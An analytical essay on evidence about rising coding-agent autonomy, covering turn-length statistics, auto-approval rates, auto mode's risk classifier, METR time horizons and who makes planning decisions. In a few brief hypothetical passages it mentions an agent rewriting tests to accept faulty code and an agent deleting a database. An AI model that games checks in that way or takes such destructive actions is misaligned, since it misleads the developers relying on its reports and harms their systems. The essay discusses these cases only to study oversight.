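# Rising coding agent autonomy as evidence about wider delegation to AI

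## The question and the terms it needs

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and repeats these steps until it finishes a programming task or stops. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Earlier programming assistants mostly suggested the next few lines while a person typed, whereas a coding agent carries out a request written in ordinary English. Since these products appeared in 2025, people have let them work unattended for longer and have approved fewer of their steps by hand.

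The rise in coding agent autonomy is a change in how programmers work, but it might also be evidence for three broader claims. Lawyers and accountants may soon delegate their work in the same way. The companies that build AI may delegate their research, much of which is programming. And if programmers have stopped checking the agents' work, it may be because the agents have proved reliable. Whether the change supports any of these claims depends on exactly what has changed, and the usual terms are loose enough to cause confusion about that.

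### One session, from request to merge

In a worked example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file that handles logins. (A test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks whether the result is correct.) The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, and runs the tests again. All three pass. The agent then reports that the bug is fixed and stops.

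A coding agent runs on a simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's product. The language model receives the user's request and produces either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command to run. If the model requests a tool, the surrounding program runs the command, adds the output to the text the model has already received, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message and no further tool request. That message may be a report of success or a question.

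A turn is everything between the user's message and the agent's next stop. A session is one continuous use of the agent, made up of one or more turns. If the developer replies that the fix broke something else, a second turn begins in the same session. In the documentation just mentioned, however, Anthropic uses "turn" for a single pass through the loop, so the login job took four turns by Anthropic's definition and one by Bolin's. Studies of how long agents run use the longer unit. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, for example, defines a turn as a run of activity bounded by human input.

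After the developer types her request, a setting determines how much more she has to do. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and shows a permission prompt so the user can allow or refuse the action. The login job would produce about three prompts, one for each test run and one for the edit. She can reduce that number by allowing the test command in advance or by choosing a mode that lets file edits through. Auto-approval means any setting under which the agent acts without asking the user to permit each step. It includes Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a second model, the classifier, screens actions and blocks those it rates as risky, and the mode for bypassing permissions, in which almost nothing is blocked.

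Users do not always choose the setting. On 14 August 2026, Claude Code began starting new sessions in auto mode on most of its subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Later versions extended this default to terminal sessions on nearly every kind of account. A developer who had never changed the setting went from approving steps to not approving them without deciding to.

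The developer can interrupt the agent, which means stopping it in the middle of a turn. In Claude Code, this takes one press of the Escape key. She can also type a correction while the agent keeps working. According to Anthropic's guide to the product, the model receives the correction within the same turn, once the current commands finish. A user can therefore steer actively without interrupting. On larger jobs, the agent may start subagents, which are other agents that each work separately on one part of the task and return a summary. The developer normally sees the summary but not every step behind it.

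Mistakes in files are easy to undo because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, which the developer can restore. There is no such copy for a sent message or a change to a live database, and permission prompts matter most for those actions.

When the agent stops, its work usually sits on one machine or in a separate copy of the code. To get it into the shared version, the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add a set of changes. Colleagues can read the changes line by line, comment on them, and accept or reject the request. Accepting it is called merging. Some teams now do nearly all their checking when they review the pull request. Anthropic reports that engineers at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, leave agents running overnight and find finished pull requests to review in the morning.

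A permission prompt lets the user stop a harmful action, such as deleting a database, before it happens, but the user learns very little from it about whether the finished code is any good. Pull request review comes too late to prevent the deletion, but a reviewer might notice that the new login code lets in the wrong people. So we can't infer from a fall in step-by-step approval whether people check the result more or less.

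### Three senses of autonomy

When people say that coding agents have become more autonomous, they may mean that the models can do more without help, that users let them do more, or that in actual use the agents run longer or take more actions before a person steps in.

The first two are easy to separate. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, compares the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still get approval first. The paper rates each system on what it can do and, separately, on what the company authorises it to do. The first rating sets only an upper limit on the second. Authorisation depends largely on whether an action can be undone. In their view, the changes a coding agent saves to a version-controlled project can be undone, but the commands an agent sends to a chemical process cannot. *Levels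 of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, goes further and treats autonomy as a design choice about how far the agent is built to run without its user. By that definition, a program that can only do arithmetic, but does it all day unsupervised, has a good deal of autonomy and hardly any ability.

"What the user permits" is a simplification, because the vendor chooses the default, an employer's administrators can forbid auto mode, and the user chooses from the remaining options.

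How much autonomy an agent exercises in practice depends on all of this and on the task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes it as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Auto mode, for example, also encourages the model to keep going where it might otherwise have stopped to ask a question. That should lengthen turns even if the model is no better and the user no more trusting. Subagents that work in parallel should shorten turns, since the same work then takes less time. And if a user permits everything but asks only for ten-second jobs, the records will show only short turns.

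Each sense of autonomy needs its own kind of measurement. Test scores help show what a model can do, settings and approvals help show what users permit, and the length of turns helps show what happens in use. Researchers often use test scores in place of the other two. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Anthropic's term "deployment overhang", for cases where models could handle more autonomy than people grant them, depends on keeping these senses separate.

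### Time horizon

The best-known measure of what models can do is the time horizon, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It does not measure how long the AI works, as the name might suggest, and this distinction is important when discussing how long agents run.

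METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.) It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any human length. If t is the time a task takes a person, h the 50% horizon and b a number for how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, the curve can be written as

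p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, whatever b is. For a hypothetical model with an h of two hours and a b of 1, the chance is 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour one.

The formula for time horizon does not include the agent's own running time. Time horizon therefore measures the difficulty of a task, unlike turn length, which measures elapsed time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. An agent can also run for far longer than its horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, solved one after another, as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and an agent could keep working through them well past its horizon. Waiting for slow tests may also lengthen a run.

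A horizon of X hours also doesn't mean that people can safely hand over every task shorter than X. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, says that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly where errors are damaging and hard to detect. The human times come from people new to the project, so a "two-hour task" may take much less time for someone who knows the code. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that people still write their own emails, even though most emails take less than an hour and models have horizons longer than that.

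### Three inferences

To delegate is to give an agent a task together with some of the decisions about how, or whether, to do it. The first inference runs from delegation in programming to delegation elsewhere:

A1. People leave coding agents to work unattended for longer.

A2. The causes of this are not peculiar to software.

A3. Therefore, people will delegate other knowledge work in the same way.

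Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) states the conclusion cautiously, saying that what happens on Claude Code "may be a preview of where knowledge work is headed". This conclusion depends mainly on A2. Code is unusual because one can run it to see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, an expert may need a long time to find out whether an agent's work is right, and in its study of agent autonomy Anthropic itself leaves open whether those fields will follow. Even if A2 holds and the causes are general, such as better models, something particular to other fields could still hold delegation back.

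The second inference concerns a single field:

B1. AI research consists largely of engineering, which people already delegate to coding agents.

B2. The rest of the research will follow.

B3. Therefore, people will delegate AI research.

The argument here depends almost entirely on B2, which is a prediction. B1 gives B2 some support only if the remaining parts of research, such as choosing which question to study or deciding what a result means, share whatever made the engineering easy to hand over. Delegating research tasks also does not necessarily get research done faster. METR warns that halving the number of human interventions an AI needs does not halve the human labour, because the remaining failures are probably more complex and take longer to sort out.

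The third inference is about whether people are right to do what they are doing:

C1. People check the work of coding agents less.

C2. They still catch the errors that matter.

C3. Therefore, their trust is calibrated.

Calibrated trust means relying on an agent more or less according to how reliable it is on the task at hand. C2 is the premise in doubt, since much of the remaining checking could be nominal oversight, meaning approval that would seldom catch an error. Even if C2 is true, C3 does not quite follow. Someone who gives every piece of work the same quick glance, and happens to have an agent that rarely fails, will miss little of importance, but her reliance does not vary with the agent's reliability. For C3 to hold, she would have to check more carefully where the agent is less reliable.

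Some of the inferences could be true while others are false. For example, people might delegate half the economy's paperwork to AI because they trust it far more than they should, in which case A3 would be true and C3 false.

### What makes an observation evidence

All three inferences start from much the same observation, so it matters how much that observation can support. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely if the first is true. Even a striking observation favours neither if it is equally likely under both.

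A queue outside a café may mean that the coffee is very good or that the service is very slow. If good cafés and slow ones both have queues on eight mornings out of ten, seeing a queue doesn't help you tell which kind this is. If slow cafés have queues on only four mornings out of ten, a queue is twice as likely where the coffee is good, so seeing one should double the odds of good coffee. Watching how fast the line moves would help more.

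Users might let agents work unattended for longer because they have learned that the agents are reliable, or merely because they have grown tired of permission prompts. The shape of the increase can separate explanations that the increase alone cannot. Anthropic reasons that if better models were the whole cause, running times should jump with each new release, whereas habits that build up slowly should produce a smoother climb. After the change of default in August 2026, manual approvals should fall whatever users think of their agents, so a fall from that date is very weak evidence of growing trust.

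## How long coding agents run unattended

The claim that people leave coding agents alone for longer rests largely on Anthropic's study of February 2026. Claude Code is Anthropic's product, so the researchers could follow its sessions from beginning to end. They measured how long Claude ran in each turn, counting an interruption by the user as the end. They included only interactive sessions, in which a person converses with the agent, and excluded runs started by a script or timer.

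The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also roughly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January, and the study elsewhere gives it as about 42 minutes. A developer who sends an agent forty messages every working day would see a turn that long about once every five weeks.

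Anthropic also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved nothing by hand in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

These two percentages compare people with different amounts of experience, so they don't show that auto-approval rose across all users over those months. They may not show that individual users became more likely to auto-approve, either. The chart covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. To find out whether people changed with experience, one would have to compare the same users' early and late sessions.

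### A vendor's figures for its client companies

For a 2026 analysis, Jellyfish Research linked Claude Code activity records from client companies to the code those companies produced on GitHub. The median session lasted 1 minute, the 95th percentile was 8 minutes, the 99th was 27 and the 99.9th was 94. Jellyfish sells software that tracks the output of engineering teams, so it has a commercial interest in how much agents get done.

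Jellyfish's 94 minutes is about twice Anthropic's 45, but the longest runs may not have doubled again within a few months, because the two companies measured different users in different ways. Anthropic's figures cover everyone who used Claude Code interactively, including hobbyists, while Jellyfish's cover employees of firms that buy its software. Jellyfish did not separate interactive sessions from scripted ones, which can run for hours with nobody there to stop them. It also presents the 94 minutes as the length of a session, which may contain many turns. If a user types a correction while the agent works, the turn ends under Jellyfish's definition but continues under Anthropic's until the agent stops.

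The arithmetic differs as well. Jellyfish computes the length of a turn in "wall minutes":

wall minutes = (end − start) / 60 + 1

The times are in seconds but recorded only to the minute, and the result includes any time the agent was idle. The lowest value the formula can give is one minute, so a ten-second job and a fifty-second job both come out as one minute if each starts and ends within the same clock minute. Jellyfish's median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds, but it would be equally consistent with 20 seconds.

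The idle gaps matter more for the long runs. In a small sample of the longest ones, Jellyfish Research found an agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated testing and release process, and another that was running a scheduled check every ten minutes and producing nothing. Juraj Blahunka, a developer who timed a whole night of agent work, describes a similar pattern in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026). One Claude Code session acted as manager and started a fresh agent for each new feature of his iPhone app. The agents built eleven features in 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of that time. That figure comes from a single night, and the AI agent that sorted the time into categories estimated its own error at about 10%. After he made a few changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many features.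 His agents could do the same work in much less time once they waited less, so a long run is not necessarily a large piece of work.

Jellyfish Research reports that the longest turns were the most productive, with about twenty times as many saved changes and eleven times as many merged pull requests per turn as ordinary ones. But the longest 0.1% lasted about ninety times as long as the median, so they probably produced less per minute. Jellyfish also classes 83% of these turns as having low supervision, meaning the user was active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns in the shortest nine-tenths. Much of that difference follows from length alone, because thirty seconds of typing is half of a one-minute turn but only about half a percent of a 94-minute one.

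### Other products and background runs

The largest set of records comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.5 million sessions from 3.2 million users in the United States, recorded in two of Microsoft's code editors during the first week of June 2026. The median turn took 63 seconds, close to Anthropic's figure despite the different product, users and month. One week of data cannot show a trend, but running time within that week was unevenly spread, with a mean turn of 396 seconds, slightly more than the 90th percentile of 392.

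For the mean to be that high, a few very long turns must account for most of the running time. Half the turns took at most 63 seconds, the next quarter at most 163 and the next 15% at most 392. Together, these 90% of turns contributed at most about 131 seconds to the mean. The longest 10% must therefore have contributed at least the other 265 seconds, or two-thirds of all running time (assuming that the percentiles refer to single turns). So agents could be doing most of their running in long, unattended stretches even though the median turn lasts about a minute.

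All these figures describe people using an agent in an editor or a terminal. Agents also run in the background. The developer assigns a task, and the agent works on the vendor's servers and opens a pull request when it is done. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,581 pull requests that Copilot's background agent opened on public projects between August and November 2025. The agent's first run on a task took a median of 14.9 minutes, about twenty times the median turn in Claude Code at around the same time. The middle half of first runs took between 10.4 and 21.2 minutes.

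Records of interactive sessions leave out background runs, so they can understate how long agents work unattended. If a developer moves hour-long jobs from her terminal to the background, her longest interactive turns get shorter, even though she leaves agents alone as much as before or more. Anthropic's study of expertise, with data to April 2026, also covers only interactive sessions.

Sohail and colleagues also found that merged pull requests had shorter first runs than rejected ones (a median of 14.1 minutes against 17.1), which is a reason not to treat a long run as a sign of success. This is perhaps because the agent takes longer on harder tasks. The 58% of pull requests with "no human intervention" were those where nobody asked the agent to do more work. Developers closed 38% of these without merging them, and made their own changes to 38% of the ones they merged. Developers merged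 the agent's work without sending it back or altering it in only about 22% of all the pull requests.

Background running has not grown everywhere. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 runs of GitHub's background agents on popular public projects. Daily runs rose to about 3,000 in early April 2026 and fell to about 840 by September. Nearly all of these runs were Copilot's, so developers may have moved to other products or to agents on their own machines. The background runs averaged about 46 actions (file edits, commands and so on), whereas Liu and colleagues counted fewer than 8 per turn for Copilot in the editor.

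Some users have begun to run several agents at once, which turn length doesn't measure. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and American business schools, adds up the time each user's Codex agents ran in a day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, and it had risen by nearly 88% since early April. Over a similar period, the 99th percentile rose by roughly 25% among users at other organisations and 50% among individual subscribers, from much lower levels. These totals exclude batch scripts and other non-interactive runs.

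The amount of work people give to agents can grow much faster than the length of a turn, since 71 hours could be 213 turns of twenty minutes each. Running agents in parallel is common mainly at OpenAI. About two-thirds of outside users never had two agents running at once during the week in question, compared with 11% of OpenAI's staff. Total use has also grown fastest at OpenAI. According to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, the cost of its researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently doubled about every month.

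### Why the longest turns got longer

Better models, growing trust, product changes and a changing mix of users could each have lengthened the longest turns. Anthropic argues that better models don't fully explain the increase, because the 99.9th percentile turn length rose smoothly through several model releases. Jellyfish Research, by contrast, saw a jump with a new model. For two months, the 99.9th percentile turn with Opus 4.6 took between 70 and 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, it started lower, passed 150 minutes while the first users were trying the model out, and settled near 90 minutes by late April 2026.

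These results conflict less than they seem to. Jellyfish plotted each model separately, while Anthropic combined all models and averaged over seven days. If a new model doubled the length of users' longest turns, but only a sixth of users switched to it each week, the combined line would climb for six weeks without a jump. The smooth rise therefore rules out a sudden effect on everyone at once, but better models could still have caused much of it. Jellyfish's jump is weak evidence that better models lengthen runs. Opus 4.7 settled at 90 minutes, which is within the range of Opus 4.6, so little of the gain lasted. The people who try a model in its first weeks are also likely to be enthusiasts with big jobs waiting.

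A better model can also shorten turns by doing the same work faster. If turns still get longer, users must be asking for more or stopping the agent less. There is some evidence that they are asking for more. Johnston and colleagues had an automated classifier estimate how long each request to Codex would take an experienced person. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. Users might be making larger requests because they trust agents more, or because agents have become able to do such work.

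Anthropic's figures from its own staff are ambiguous in the same way. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude, while the average number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users grant more autonomy, but an agent that makes fewer mistakes also gives people fewer reasons to step in, even if they watch it as closely as before.

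The rise in auto-approval with experience is the most direct evidence of growing trust, and Anthropic describes it as a steady accumulation of trust. Besides the selection problem, the default setting may explain part of the rise, as the study acknowledges. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so every new user began at the cautious end and could only move toward more auto-approval. Some of those who moved may always have wanted fewer prompts but taken a while to change the setting.

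Auto mode arrived too late to explain the rise between September and January, but it makes later approval figures hard to compare with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as an opt-in research preview for customers on the Team plan, and since August 2026 most subscribers have started in it. Before then, a session without manual approvals usually meant that someone had changed a setting, so the share of such sessions reflected users' choices. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions still began in the mode that bypasses permissions, according to Anthropic's announcement of the new default. Now that new accounts start in auto mode, learning what users want would require counting the people who switch back to manual approval.

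Sessions without manual approval are also harder to compare over time, because a classifier may now check the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without any check, while the classifier screens nearly everything else, including most commands. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code also suspends standing permissions that would allow almost any command. For the many people who had set up such permissions to avoid prompts, switching to auto mode adds a check, even though they would be recorded as approving less by hand.

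Auto mode also affects running times, because in Manual mode the agent waits for an answer at every prompt. When the classifier blocks an action in auto mode, the agent receives the reason and usually either finds a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. If turns in Claude Code have lengthened since August, auto mode could account for some of the increase, even if neither the models nor users' trust in them had changed.

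The remaining cause is the mix of users, which can move an average even when every individual stays the same. Suppose that new users auto-approve 20% of their sessions and experienced users 40%, and that experienced users account for 30% of all sessions. The overall rate is then

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26%

If the experienced share grows to 50%, the overall rate becomes

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%

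Auto-approval has gone up by four percentage points, and nobody has changed their habits.

An influx of newcomers can hide a real rise in the same way. Starting from that 30%, let both groups auto-approve a tenth more than before, so that new users are at 22% and experienced users at 44%. If newcomers meanwhile push the experienced share back down to 30%, the overall rate is

0.3 × 44% + 0.7 × 22% = 28.6%

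Everyone has become more willing to let the agent run, and yet the total has fallen.

An influx of new users probably explains part of the decline in the 99.9th percentile of turn length after mid-January. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, according to Anthropic. If the newcomers took as many turns as the established users but none of the very long ones, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of the established users' turns, and the 99.9th percentile would drop to what had been their 99.8th. Anthropic also suggests that people went back from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that there were fewer Copilot sessions at weekends than on weekdays, but that the agent did more work in each.

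Codex's users have changed even more. OpenAI reports in its summary of the Codex study that between August 2025 and June 2026 the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individual subscribers and 189-fold in organisations, faster than the number of developers. An average over all Codex users in 2026 therefore describes a very different group from the same average a year earlier.

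The mix of users may have made the original rise look smaller than it was. Claude Code was also growing quickly in the autumn of 2025, and if most newcomers were cautious, the longest turns grew longer despite them. Most likely, a small group of heavy users did leave Claude alone for longer, partly because models were better and partly because tasks were bigger. It is much harder to tell how much of the increase was due to trust. That would require data on the same people's running times over several months, separately for each model.

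### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its figures that there is a significant deployment overhang. It reasons that if turns lengthened while the models stayed the same, those models could have run that long earlier and people were limiting them. It adds that its own staff had more success with fewer interventions. It also compares METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours with its own running times, where even the 99.9th percentile turn lasts about 42 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI also argue that models can already do more than people ask of them.

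In the same study, Anthropic warns against comparing its figures with METR's. METR tests models in an idealised setting, where no human takes part and mistakes have no real consequences. Its five-hour figure also measures how long the work would take a person, not how long the model runs. In a footnote, Anthropic says it does not try to reason across the two measures and mentions METR only because readers may wonder why Anthropic's numbers are so much lower. Yet in the main text, Anthropic says the two measures together suggest that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. Jellyfish Research mixes up the measures more openly, using METR's trend to predict how many hours agents will soon be able to run.

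Anthropic gives the warning too little weight. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. If Claude works at that speed, its longest turns may already be as demanding as the tasks at its time horizon, and the gap between five hours and 42 minutes disappears. The median turn would then correspond to about five minutes of human work. That is far below what the model can do, but people may have wanted only something small. A model also fails half the tasks at its time horizon, so users may be right to avoid delegating tasks that long.

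The argument from the smooth rise is the better one, and it doesn't depend on METR. If the same people let the same model, in the same version of the product, run for longer in December than in October and were happy with the results, they were probably too cautious in October. But Anthropic's running times combine different people, models and versions. The figures from its own staff include a measure of success, but those employees also had newer models by December.

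Even if there is an overhang, users may have good reasons for it. SlashData, a developer research firm, surveyed 2,063 developers in the third quarter of 2026. Only 7% said that nothing limited the autonomy they gave agents, according to the Japanese trade press report *「AIエージェントに開発を任せ切れない」 “見えない実行コスト”が自律性を妨げる* from ITmedia. About a third (34%) said they held back because it is hard to estimate a task's cost before the agent runs it, a concern that has grown as vendors move from flat subscriptions to charging by use. SlashData found that the three main limits all concerned control over the agent (what it can reach, how much code it changes and what it costs) rather than its ability to do the job.

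This supports Anthropic's view that people use less autonomy than the models could handle. But a developer might keep her agent to short jobs because she can't tell what a long one will cost, not because she underestimates the agent. SlashData expects developers would delegate more if they could see a likely price and a maximum before each task. Agents would then run for longer even if the models didn't improve and nobody trusted their work more.

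## Who decides what in delegated coding

How long an agent runs is a poor guide to how much a person has delegated. Suppose a developer tells an agent to change the dates in 900 files from the American format to the international one, and to run the tests after each file. The agent may work for hours, but it decides almost nothing important, because she has already chosen the goal, the method and the test of success. Another developer asks an agent to add a database to his new app and to use whatever works best. Within a minute the agent picks one and starts installing it, and his company may have to keep using it for years.

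The first developer has delegated execution: which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. The second has also delegated some of the planning, which means deciding what to build, which approach to take and what counts as done.

Deciding and executing can be hard to tell apart. In the earlier login example, the agent corrected the code, but it could have rewritten the tests to accept the faulty behaviour. Both look like execution because the agent is editing a file, but rewriting the tests changes what counts as done. Records of running time and approvals would look the same in both cases.

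### Counting decisions

In its June 2026 study of expertise, Anthropic tried to measure who makes each kind of decision. The study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model lists the meaningful decisions in each session's transcript, labels each one as planning or execution, and credits it to either the user or Claude. This gives each session two scores, the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions.

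On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That slightly oversimplifies the split, since Claude also made about 30% of the planning decisions.

Those three may matter more than the other seven. The scores count every decision equally, so a user who specifies nine details of a web page and leaves the choice of database to Claude gets 90% for planning. Averages also don't show how much sessions differ. In most sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding agent use, the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it. This doesn't show who made the decisions, but the user's role clearly varies a lot between sessions.

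The classifier is a version of Claude, so one of Anthropic's models is judging how much another one decided. Anthropic checked some of its classifiers against automatic records. For example, over 90% of the sessions that a classifier labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But no automatic record shows who made a decision. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on most sessions, which is only mildly reassuring because two models can make the same mistake. People could check the labels, but Anthropic warns that the sessions may be too long and complex for them to label reliably.

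Some decisions are difficult to credit to one party. If Claude proposes a plan and the user replies "yes", both contributed to the decision, but the classifier has to credit only one. A different rule for such cases could change the 70% figure considerably. Transcripts also omit anything the user decided beforehand but never typed.

The study leaves out scripted runs and use through other companies' code editors. Anthropic says that much of the editor use is automated, and that even when a user is present it can't see the whole session. It describes the non-interactive part as a substantial share of activity, and including it could move the planning figure in either direction. Someone who writes a nightly script to install a fixed list of updates has done the planning, but an agent run every night to look for bugs and fix whatever it finds chooses its own work.

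### Actions per prompt

Anthropic also found that Claude took an average of about 10 actions after each user message. The average was about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about 8 when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

Claude would be expected to take more actions per prompt when it makes more of the decisions, but the two measures are not independent, because users mostly express their decisions by typing prompts. If a user types only "build me a booking site", the classifier has few user decisions to find, and all of Claude's actions follow from one prompt. Sending six corrections along the way would raise the user's share of the decisions and probably lower the number of actions per prompt.

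Actions per prompt also rose with expertise, from about 5 in novice sessions to about 12 in expert sessions. Expertise here is specific to the task. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. Her prompt might set off a long chain of actions even though she has done nearly all the planning. Actions per prompt therefore can't measure how much planning people delegate, because the number can be high whether the user has planned very little or very well.

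The gap between experts and novices also shrinks in a fairer comparison. With the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family held constant, Anthropic found that each step up its five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions per prompt. There are four steps from novice to expert, so the difference compounds to

1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41

An expert then gets about 41% more actions per prompt than a novice, compared with 140% more in the raw figures (12 actions versus 5). Even the 41% may partly reflect how Claude rated expertise, since one sign it looked for was how precisely users framed their instructions.

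### Whether planning is moving to the agent

The rise in autonomy would be much stronger evidence for wider delegation if agents were gradually taking over the planning. Anthropic's study doesn't establish this. Its main text gives the planning and execution shares only as averages for the whole seven months. Users' share of planning would average about 70% if it had fallen steadily from 80% to 60%, but also if it had risen steadily from 60% to 80%.

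Anthropic reports that between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what similar jobs cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. So people were giving Claude more valuable jobs, but they may have planned those jobs as closely as before.

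Anthropic suggests watching whether a user's expertise comes to matter less for a session's success, which would probably mean that models have begun to supply the judgment users now bring. Expertise still mattered in these seven months.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues offer a scale for describing who does what. It has five levels, each named after the user's role.

| User's role | Who plans | What the user does |
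|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | Calls on the agent for particular pieces of work |
| Collaborator | Both | Shares out the work, edits what the agent produces and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Mostly the agent | Answers the agent's questions, states preferences and asks for changes |
| Approver | The agent | Steps in when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a risky action |
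| Observer | The agent | Reads a log and can switch the agent off |

A session with Anthropic's average split of decisions fits best at the collaborator level. The user leads the planning with contributions from Claude, and can edit the code or take over. But Claude makes 80% of the execution decisions, more than "collaborator" suggests. The scale has only one dimension, while in coding people have delegated execution much further than planning. Where Claude makes over 80% of the planning decisions, the user is closer to a consultant or an approver, depending on how often Claude asks for her views.

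A developer who approves commands in Manual mode is an operator or a collaborator on this scale, not an "approver", if she also planned the work. Turning on auto-approval doesn't make her an observer, because she still sets the task and can correct or stop the agent. The higher rate of auto-approval among experienced Claude Code users may therefore involve no change of role.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the scale's five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. In managing risk, execution deserves as much attention as planning, because an agent that follows a person's plan can still delete a database while carrying it out.

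### What developers report

Developers' own accounts provide a check on Anthropic's transcripts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The researchers had planned to ask about Feng's five roles, but pilot participants found the roles difficult and slow to interpret. The final survey instead used a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work) for each of 11 development activities.

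About half of the developers gave agents high autonomy (a 4 or 5) for testing (53%) and documentation (51%). Fewer did so for security and compliance (39%) and fewest for planning (34%). This agrees with Anthropic's finding that people keep more of the planning, though the difference is smaller. The 34% isn't comparable to the 30% of planning decisions that Claude made, because one is a share of developers and the other a share of decisions. A developer who gives an agent high autonomy to draft a plan may also rewrite half of it afterward.

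Wu and colleagues also asked whether autonomy depends more on the developer or on the activity. Their statistical model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + developer effect + activity effect + remainder

The developer effect is how far one developer's ratings tend to be above or below everyone else's, and the activity effect is the same measure for an activity such as testing. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in the ratings (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 32.7%), and differences between activities for 2.1% (0.4% to 4.8%). Neither explained the remaining 70.3%. A second model, which didn't assume equal distances between the points on the scale, gave nearly the same result.

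So it helps far more to know who is using the agent than what kind of work it is doing. Developers may still care about the task, despite the 2.1% figure. Suppose Ann gives her agent a 5 for testing and a 1 for planning, while Ben does the reverse. Both care a great deal about the activity, but each activity and each developer averages 3, so all of the variation ends up in the remainder. Wu and colleagues point out that the remainder may include this kind of difference as well as measurement error.

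Some evidence suggests that part of it is real. Before building a coding agent that learns when to check in with its user, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026, *Hedwig*) surveyed 21 software engineers. They found that the same programmer may want strict oversight of some files or actions and much lighter oversight of others. A category as broad as "testing" would miss much of this variation because it covers both a hobby website and a payment system. Eleven of the 21 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, which would let them control the direction without supervising each step.

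The differences between developers may be somewhat smaller than they look, since one person can give a 4 where another would give a 3. But if the differences are mostly real, the habits of today's heavy users are a weak guide to how the next group of users will behave, even for the same kind of work.

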